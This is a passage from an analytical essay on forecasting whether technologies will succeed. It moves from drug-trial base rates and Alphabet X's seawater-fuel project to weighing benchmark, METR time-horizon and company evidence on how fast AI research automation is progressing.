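These figures also show how much a successful animal test raises the odds, because regulators have traditionally required one before a trial on people. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected published failure rates going back to 1963 and found that between 80 and 91 percent of drugs entering Phase I never reached the market. They attribute 77 percent of reported failures to biological causes, such as poor safety or efficacy, and take this as a sign of the limits of animal testing.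 Several of these researchers belong to organizations that oppose animal experiments. A critic offered other explanations, including companies' decisions about how to run trials, but they rejected these in *Six decades of evidence*. The rate matters more for a forecast than the cause does, and a drug that did well enough in animals to reach human trials has had a 9 to 20 percent chance of reaching the market.

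### Testing the most doubtful requirement first

The order in which a team tests its requirements doesn't change the chance of success, but it changes how much the team spends before finding out that it will fail. Suppose each of the five independent requirements above costs $1 million to test, and the team stops at the first failure. Testing from easiest to hardest will cost $3.4 million on average, while testing from hardest to easiest will cost $2.2 million.

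Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research lab X, gives a popular version of this advice in *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016). He imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. The team should spend no time on the pedestal until it knows whether it can train the monkey. He expects some people to build the pedestal first anyway, because the boss will eventually ask how the work is going, and they want something to show besides a list of reasons why monkeys are hard to teach.

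In the formula, P(D) is close to 1 for the pedestal because anyone can build one, so finishing it barely changes the odds that the monkey will recite Shakespeare. But Annie Duke, a poker champion who writes about decisions, points out that people are reluctant to abandon work they have already paid for, so money spent on the easy parts makes it harder to quit when the hard part turns out to be impossible.

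Teller's advice needs a correction when the tests have different costs. If test A costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, and test B costs *b* and succeeds with probability *q*, then doing A first costs *a* + *pb* on average, and doing B first costs *b* + *qa*. A should come first if *a* / (1 − *p*) is smaller than *b* / (1 − *q*). The team should divide each test's cost by its chance of failure and start with the lowest result. A $10 million test with a 50 percent chance of failure gives 20, and a $1 million test with a 10 percent chance gives 10, so the easy test should come first. The team should therefore look for a cheap way to test the hardest requirement, such as a calculation.

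### Fuel from seawater

X's Project Foghorn tested its hardest requirement in this way. In the summer of 2013, somebody at X read a paper by Matthew Eisaman, who had worked out a way to turn seawater into fuel. Kathy Hannun volunteered to lead an investigation, and Eisaman later joined her team. The team wanted to know whether anyone could sell the fuel at the price of gasoline within five to ten years.

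Most of the inorganic carbon in seawater is bicarbonate. Hohne (2021) explains in *Quitting = optimism?* that the team used an electrochemical process to make the water more acidic, which turned the bicarbonate into dissolved carbon dioxide that they could draw off as a gas. They planned to make hydrogen separately by splitting water with renewable electricity, then heat the two gases with a catalyst to form a liquid fuel. Burning the fuel would return to the air only the carbon that the sea had absorbed from it.

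The team did make fuel from seawater. Teller called the core technology relatively straightforward to build, and the hard part was the cost. If the project began with, say, a 5 percent chance of success and an 80 percent chance of producing a working prototype, making the fuel should have raised its chance of success only to about 6 percent.

Hannun (2016) recounts in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* that the team had decided at the start to stop if it couldn't see a way to produce the energy equivalent of a gallon of gasoline for $5 within five years. The team based this limit on the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, where gasoline then cost the equivalent of about $8 a gallon. It allowed $3 for distribution, marketing and profit, which left $5 to make the fuel.

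Half of the team's work went into estimating costs. One member, a chemical engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries, made sure the estimates included maintenance, labor, taxes and overhead. The team got the cost of extracting carbon dioxide from experiments on the prototype and the cost of hydrogen from people in industry. Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change* reports that, according to Teller, the team originally thought it could make the fuel for $5 to $6 per gallon, but after two years the estimate was closer to $15. Gasoline had meanwhile dropped to about $3.

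X ended the project at a staff meeting in January 2016, and Business Standard reports that everyone on the team received a bonus. The bonus makes sense if an employer wants honest estimates, since people who expect to lose out if a project ends will find reasons to continue it.

The team later published part of its analysis in *Indirect ocean capture of atmospheric CO2* (Eisaman, Rivest and colleagues, 2018), which estimated that using the process to keep a metric ton of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere would probably cost $604, or $373 at best, even next to a desalination plant. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and making an equivalent amount of sea fuel takes roughly that much. At those prices, the carbon would cost about $5.40 per gallon, or $3.40 at best, not counting the hydrogen. This rough estimate suggests that the project missed its target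 by a wide margin, although the cost of avoiding a ton of emissions is not the same as the price of a ton of raw material.

Hannun found it harder than she had expected to decide that a flaw was fatal. She kept asking how the team could know that a breakthrough wasn't close, but no result could have ruled one out. Under the stopping rule, the team only had to judge whether it could make fuel at $5 within five years, which was a question it could answer. Hannun still thought cheaper hydrogen and carbon dioxide were possible, but she thought X was the wrong place to do the research.

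### Base rates and who gets counted

All these calculations need a starting probability. The best source is usually a *base rate*, the share of comparable past projects that succeeded. Hohne writes that only a small handful of the hundreds of ideas at X grow into sizable projects. Someone with a new idea at X should start from a chance of a few percent and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the idea.

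Wishful thinking can influence which technologies a forecaster counts as "comparable". Suppose a company is developing a cancer vaccine. In Wong and colleagues' data, vaccines against infectious diseases have a 33.4 percent chance of approval from the start of Phase I, while cancer drugs have a 3.4 percent chance. The company can raise its forecast tenfold by describing its product as a vaccine. A cancer vaccine has something in common with both groups, but its makers have to overcome the difficulties of treating cancer, so the lower figure is probably the better starting point.

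The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a procedure that makes it harder to drop a discouraging case after seeing how it would affect the forecast. An administrator first defines the project being forecast, with advice from experts who are unbiased or who have opposing biases. At least five experts then list as many similar past cases as they can, and rate how similar each one is only after the list is finished. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the case rated most similar.

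A comparison class also has to match the project's stage. Wong and colleagues mention that the often-quoted success rate for drugs, 1 to 3 percent, is lower than their own figure because they count only drugs that have entered Phase I. If a base rate covers only projects that already have a working prototype, the evaluator shouldn't count the prototype again by raising the rate.

Records can also leave out the failures. While Foghorn was under way, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory were promoting their own seawater fuel. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fuel from Seawater?* reports that they had used it to fly a radio-controlled model of a Second World War fighter plane, and estimated that it would cost $3 to $6 per gallon and could be commercially viable in ten years. Foghorn's first estimate was in the same range and roughly tripled once the team included every cost. The Navy's process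 was different, so this doesn't show that its estimate was wrong. But someone who knew only about the model plane would have been much more optimistic about seawater fuel than someone who also knew about Foghorn.

Publicity distorts P(D) as well as the base rate. If a hundred teams try something and each has a 3 percent chance of a striking result by luck, the chance that at least one gets it is 95 percent. News that some team succeeded is then almost no evidence, although the same result from a team chosen beforehand would be impressive. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many teams tried.

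Medicine has a partial remedy. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors to register clinical trials, which makes it harder for them to report only their successes. Most other fields have nothing like this, so published accounts of failure are valuable. X has released several, including Forkin's (2025) account of Project Blixt in *Worth a Shot*. The project tried to develop a cheap, simple fusion reactor and ended when tests showed the approach would not work.

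### Brooks's rules

For some technologies, nobody has a usable record of past projects. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and cofounder of iRobot, offered a rule of thumb for such cases in a 2018 IEEE Spectrum article, *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology’s Commercial Success*. If nobody has demonstrated a technology even in the laboratory, it is a long way off, whatever the physics suggests. If only prototypes exist, it is still distant. If versions of it are already in use at scale and most of the remaining improvements are gradual, it may arrive fairly soon.

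This resembles technology readiness levels, but Brooks also looks at how much of the technology other people have already built. He considered electric cars relatively easy because manufacturers had more than a century's experience with brakes, steering and seats, and because roads, insurance and driving licenses already existed. Reusable rockets also had a long history. Engineers had landed machines on jets of gas since the 1950s, and the grid fins that steer SpaceX's returning Falcon rockets come from Soviet research of the same decade.

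Electric car makers began with most of their requirements already met. The Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through a tube with most of the air pumped out, began with almost none. Brooks argued that although no single part might be too hard to develop, its builders would have to develop many from scratch, including the tube, capsules, stations and emergency procedures.

The rules are about when a technology will reach the market, and they are weaker evidence about whether it ever will. Goddard's 1926 rocket was only a prototype, so under Brooks's rule a Moon landing would have counted as distant, and it came 43 years later. In 2018 Brooks put Waymo's driverless cars near Phoenix at the demonstration stage and predicted that such cars would spread more slowly than enthusiasts thought, beginning in restricted areas. Waymo has since sold driverless rides in several American cities,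 so a technology can leave the "distant" category within a few years.

Being close to existing practice doesn't guarantee quick adoption either. Engineers had fully defined IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, by 1996, and there was no obvious obstacle to using it. At the end of 2017, its share of traffic still ranged from under 2 percent to just over 20 percent, depending on where it was measured.

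### Numbers nobody has measured

When evaluators have neither a base rate nor a close precedent, they often estimate a probability for each requirement and multiply them. The result can look much more exact than it is. In the example with five requirements, the result was 15.1 percent, but the true figure is 6.7 percent if every estimate was 0.1 too high and 30 percent if every estimate was 0.1 too low. It would be more accurate to report a range of roughly one chance in fifteen to one in three. Even that range assumes the list is complete, since one forgotten requirement with a probability of 0.5 would halve every figure.

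The length of the list also affects the answer. A skeptic can split one requirement into ten parts, give each a seemingly generous 90 percent chance, and multiply them to get 35 percent for that requirement. That figure is too low if the parts tend to succeed or fail together. An optimist can do the reverse by merging several difficulties into one and giving it a single high probability.

The effect of a demonstration is easier to estimate than the overall chance of success, because when the goal requires D, the evaluator only has to divide the earlier forecast by P(D). People tend to misjudge P(D) once they know the result, so evaluators should write it down before the test, preferably with an estimate from someone who doubts the project. If the optimist puts P(D) at 90 percent and the skeptic at 30 percent, a successful test should raise the optimist's forecast by about a tenth and more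 than triple the skeptic's, though the skeptic may still think the project will probably fail.

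## Judging claims about progress in AI

In 2021, Mitchell revived Dreyfus's charge and applied it to deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that learn from data. People had greeted Deep Blue, then IBM's quiz-playing Watson, then OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. She thought they also assumed that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines. Go impresses people, but the party game of charades takes acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking, abilities she called "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today".

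She also thought machines lacked the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causes and objects, and were poor at forming general concepts from particular cases and at drawing analogies with earlier experience. She wrote that nobody knew how to give machines these abilities. Researchers disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would supply them or whether something more fundamental was missing.

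Some of her examples dated quickly. She listed conversational companions and self-driving cars among the technologies that had proved harder than expected. Companies now sell both, though driverless taxis run only in certain cities. Today's language models descend from GPT-3, while Deep Blue and Watson had no comparable line of successors. People had described all three systems in much the same words, so those descriptions didn't help anyone tell which method would keep improving.

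### Scores on hard tests

The ARC Prize Foundation's tests measure one ability on Mitchell's list, working out a general rule from a few cases. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The best score has risen from 3.0 to 95.0 percent, although OpenAI reported the higher figure itself. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release was 0.50 percent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

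That score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the information given to the model. Comparing 0.50 percent with 99.9 percent therefore counts a change in the harness as an improvement in the model. That may be fair if the goal is to evaluate complete systems, but then the earlier models need to be tested with the same help.

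FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the tier went from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong in 2025, but even if this happened on 42 percent of the problems, the true 2025 score would have been under 50 percent.

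In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* (2026), a weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had shortened the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check would be strong evidence, but a newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim, which should count as unconfirmed until other mathematicians have examined the proof.

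A high score on a test doesn't always mean that a model has the ability the test is named after. Mitchell complained that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from 2018, when language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. The ARC and FrontierMath results show that models can now do two things that were almost entirely beyond them a year or two earlier, but they don't show whether models can do research.

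### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has tried to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. It records how long people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate to find the model's 50 percent *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

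Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons of several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. In May it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above that.

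On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

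Success half the time is a low standard for most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. A logistic curve, the kind METR uses, links the two figures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons give a *b* of about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model's horizon would be about two minutes at 95 percent and seven seconds at 99 percent.

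Those last two figures are unreliable because they extend the curve far beyond the point where METR reported a result. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of deep learning, makes this complaint about the chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent, although reliability has been the main weakness of these systems.

The gap between the two measured horizons also suggests why models fail. If a model made independent slips at a constant rate, and any slip ruined the task, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes. Many failures must therefore have a cause other than the length of the task. For example, a short task may need a skill the model lacks.

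### A gap list for unaided research

If the goal is a system that does AI research without help, the system would have to choose a worthwhile question, design and run the experiments, notice its own mistakes, and reach results that specialists accept. It would also have to keep this up for months, succeed about as often as a good researcher, and cost no more than the results are worth.

OpenAI has set two goals on the way there. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Even that is more modest than the goal in the table.

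| Question | Results by November 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | Test builders, or the researchers who use the system | The system |
| How does anyone know it succeeded? | Mostly by automatic checks | Specialists judge it, sometimes months later |
| How long is the work? | About a week on METR's tests, at 50 percent success | Months or years |
| How much do people help? | They stepped in at least once in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks at OpenAI | Not at all |
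| What happens after a mistake? | Usually little | It can waste an expensive experiment |
| What does it cost? | $2,400 a day for the median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | Less than the research is worth |

The row on mistakes comes from METR's own description of its original tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes several differences METR listed between those tasks and real work. Computers could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few tasks required careful use of a limited resource or penalized mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since a system that can't do a week-long programming task with clear scoring is unlikely to manage a messier one. But the differences do explain how a model can succeed at the benchmark tasks and fail at real work.

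OpenAI's second report, published on November 18 and also called *Research acceleration*, shows how uneven the remaining gaps are. Its agents, models that can run programs and take many actions in a row, succeeded without help on 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 percent of requests to launch one, and 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of time to correct. An average success rate would hide a weak step that could hold up a whole project.

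People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are researchers' recollections, but they suggest that AI had begun to contribute more to the central ideas within a few months.

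Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to the full goal in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with a different model on one of the papers had much the same outcome. The agents plainly lacked something other than engineering ability, though two cases can't establish a failure rate and newer models have appeared since.

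### Tests compared with work inside companies

OpenAI's figures let us compare progress on tests with progress at work. Between March and October, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The next table shows the time horizons that the formula gives for these rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups.

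| Horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80 percent success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50 percent success, the horizon doubled in about five months, only a little slower than on METR's tests. At 80 percent, it hardly changed. The second row is less certain because it extends a curve from tasks the agents usually failed. But it shows how two people could disagree about whether the same record shows fast progress, because one wants an assistant that is often useful and the other wants a worker who needs no checking.

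Naam takes the second view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he estimates an 80 percent horizon of nine minutes from Google's internal data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's. The corresponding estimates from benchmark scores are about six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. Even with the full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long.

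The companies' data have problems too. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned to hand over work that agents do well, and would understate the improvement if they began to hand over harder work. A fixed test avoids this problem, but its tasks may not resemble the job, so an evaluator needs both kinds of evidence.

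There is also reason to expect test scores to rise faster than performance at work. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check immediately, which are also convenient tasks for a benchmark. So benchmarks tend to consist of the tasks that training improves most, much as the first year of work on machine translation dealt with the problems that were easiest to solve.

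METR's November update also tried to measure performance on tasks whose results are hard to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff were judging proposals in their own specialty. Still, the first result matters because choosing what to measure is a large part of research.

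### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If AI systems make AI research faster, past trends may underestimate future progress. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this and published its findings on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

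METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the change to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

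Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR itself pointed out that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also said that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticized a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

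Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that the company progresses 12 times as fast. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / s)

When half of the work goes 12 times faster, the whole goes only 1.85 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole would go only twice as fast. Any greater speedup requires speeding up the other half. OpenAI's September report likewise says that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

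### Constraints on further progress

None of the constraints that people now argue about is known to be impossible to overcome. Human brains do research on about 20 watts of power, so no law of nature forbids the goal. This doesn't show that a language model can reach it, just as birds didn't show that a steam-powered airplane could fly. But anyone who claims that a constraint can't be overcome has to argue that it comes from the method being used.

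Power and chips are soft constraints, but they can slow progress for years because power stations and chip factories take a long time to build. How much they matter depends on how quickly the need for computing grows. If each equal gain in ability requires several times as much computing as the last, the trend can continue only while budgets keep multiplying. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Such growth can pay for many chips, but it can't last. Starting from $100 billion, revenue that grew 8-fold every year would exceed world economic output in under four years.

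The supply of human-written text for training AI is finite. Where a computer can check answers, developers can get around this by generating as many practice problems as they like. They can't do the same for choosing a research direction, because a choice may take months to prove right or wrong. For AI that does research unaided, the most important shortage may therefore be reliable judgments of open-ended work. Nobody yet knows how far skill on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

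*Reliability.* Small failure rates compound over a long project unless the system catches and repairs its errors. An agent that writes software can run tests and try again, but if it misreads an experiment, there may be nothing to alert it. Reliability is a soft constraint as far as anyone knows, but the slow growth of the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI suggests that it doesn't automatically improve with ability.

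Prices for a given AI ability have tended to fall, but researchers respond by using more. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose 62 percent between September and October. At $2,400 a day, that use would cost $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not on what the company spends to run the agents.

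METR has also measured whether agents are worth their price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction cost them about $2,500, mostly in time spent on ideas that failed. Six models then had up to $10,000 each to improve on a fast version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The *expenditure horizon*, METR's term for the budget at which a person becomes the better investment, ranged from nothing to $3,300, depending on the model.

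METR's work at Anthropic is the closest any outsider has come to checking these constraints from inside a leading company. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. But its view of what might slow progress had changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in the conclusion. The value of this finding, like that of Feigenbaum and Feldman's statement that no hurdle was known, depends on how well anyone could look for obstacles. Readers can't judge that here because Anthropic removed the analysis.

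### The case for a ceiling

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his best-known arguments is that a model produces its answer one piece at a time, so small errors accumulate and long answers drift away from anything correct. This argument assumes that the model takes many steps without correcting its errors, which was a good description of early language models. It applies less well to agents that test their work and go back to fix mistakes, and its simplest version does not hold for a model that can finish a week-long programming task half the time.

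LeCun also holds that a system needs a model of how the physical world behaves and can't get one from text alone. Success at programming and mathematics is little evidence against this claim. The claim would become doubtful if a system built around a language model could match a trained person at planning and carrying out unfamiliar physical work, such as running experiments in a laboratory it had never seen.

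Marcus relies less on any one mechanism. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, from 2025, he called the premise of METR's chart flawed, partly because the chart rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Mitchell's example of charades illustrates the problem, since a game that takes people a minute may be harder for a machine than a day of programming. By 2026 Marcus accepted that models had become much better at writing software, but he denied that this was an important step towards broad superintelligence. His example of a missing ability was watching a new two-hour film and sensibly discussing the main points of the plot.

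Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools built around the models, such as programs that run and check code. He counts this as support for his long-held view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. He may be right, but this makes his claim narrower than it sounds. If a language model with such tools eventually did research without human help, he could still say that the model alone had a ceiling, even though the company that wanted the research would have it.

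Marcus has named results that would answer his other criticisms. He wants success rates of 95 or 99 percent, on work outside software, over projects that last months. Systems that met all three conditions would refute his doubts about reliability and breadth. A new record at a 50 percent success rate on programming tasks would not, and he has been consistent about that.

### The case from the trend

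Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. He adds that several well-informed people had expected much less acceleration than METR found, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Many people moved their forecasts earlier after the report. Mowshowitz had expected the result and says he changed his forecast only slightly.

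The trend is better evidence than any early AI program provided, because it consists of many successes. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much better. Suppose each step has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first step every value of that chance was equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next *k* steps will all succeed is

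(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, has grown from 30 seconds to about 40 hours, or roughly twelve doublings. Reaching a year of work, about 2,000 hours, would take about six more. If each doubling counts as a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 68 percent chance of six more in a row after twelve successes, compared with 25 percent after one. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a year of work in the middle of 2028.

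A long series, which Dreyfus's man in the tree did not have, also helps because it rules out every ceiling below the level already reached. In 2023 a skeptic could reasonably have suggested that language models would stall at tasks of ten minutes, or of an hour, and both suggestions have since proved wrong.

But the rule assumes that all the steps are alike, which is the point in dispute. If the tests don't measure how well a system chooses problems and judges results, all twelve doublings leave out those abilities, and more doublings on the same tests would too. Langley's increasingly long flights with small models had the same weakness as evidence.

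Other measures show a similar trend, though not all of them are independent. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months. This is close to METR's figure, but the index is also built from benchmarks, so it could share their weaknesses. Revenue is more independent, because customers pay for work they find useful, but they can find a tool very useful while still checking everything it produces.

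People who trust the trend should also be able to name results that would count against it. One would be a benchmark horizon that kept doubling through 2027 while the 80 percent horizon inside companies stayed under half an hour. Another would be agents that kept improving at programming while specialists continued to reject their research papers. Either would show that the tests no longer measured progress toward the goal, even if the curve stayed smooth.

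### Forecasts that differ by decades

Forecasts of human-level AI range from the next few years to the second half of the century. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to have its automated researcher in 2028.

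Part of this difference arises because the two forecasts are about different goals. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation in which that takes longest. OpenAI's researcher would work in one field, under supervision, in the company best placed to help it. Both forecasts could be right, and quoting them side by side as estimates of when "AGI" will arrive wrongly treats them as forecasts of the same thing.

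The rest of the disagreement is about how to weigh the evidence. Forecasters with late dates give more weight to how often predictions about AI have failed, including Simon's in 1957 and companies' promises of driverless cars for 2020. Forecasters with early dates give more weight to recent trends. The institute has found that its median expert seems to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to move the late dates earlier. But a forecaster who is wrong about every benchmark could still be right that benchmarks leave out most of the remaining work.

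Forecasts for 2047 can't be checked soon, but questions about nearer dates can distinguish the two groups. Two such questions are whether, by the end of 2027, agents at OpenAI will complete 80 percent of a fixed mix of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and whether specialists will accept papers by agents about as often as papers by people when they don't know which are which. Someone who expects an automated researcher in 2028 should give both outcomes a high probability, and someone who expects to wait until 2050 should give both a low one.
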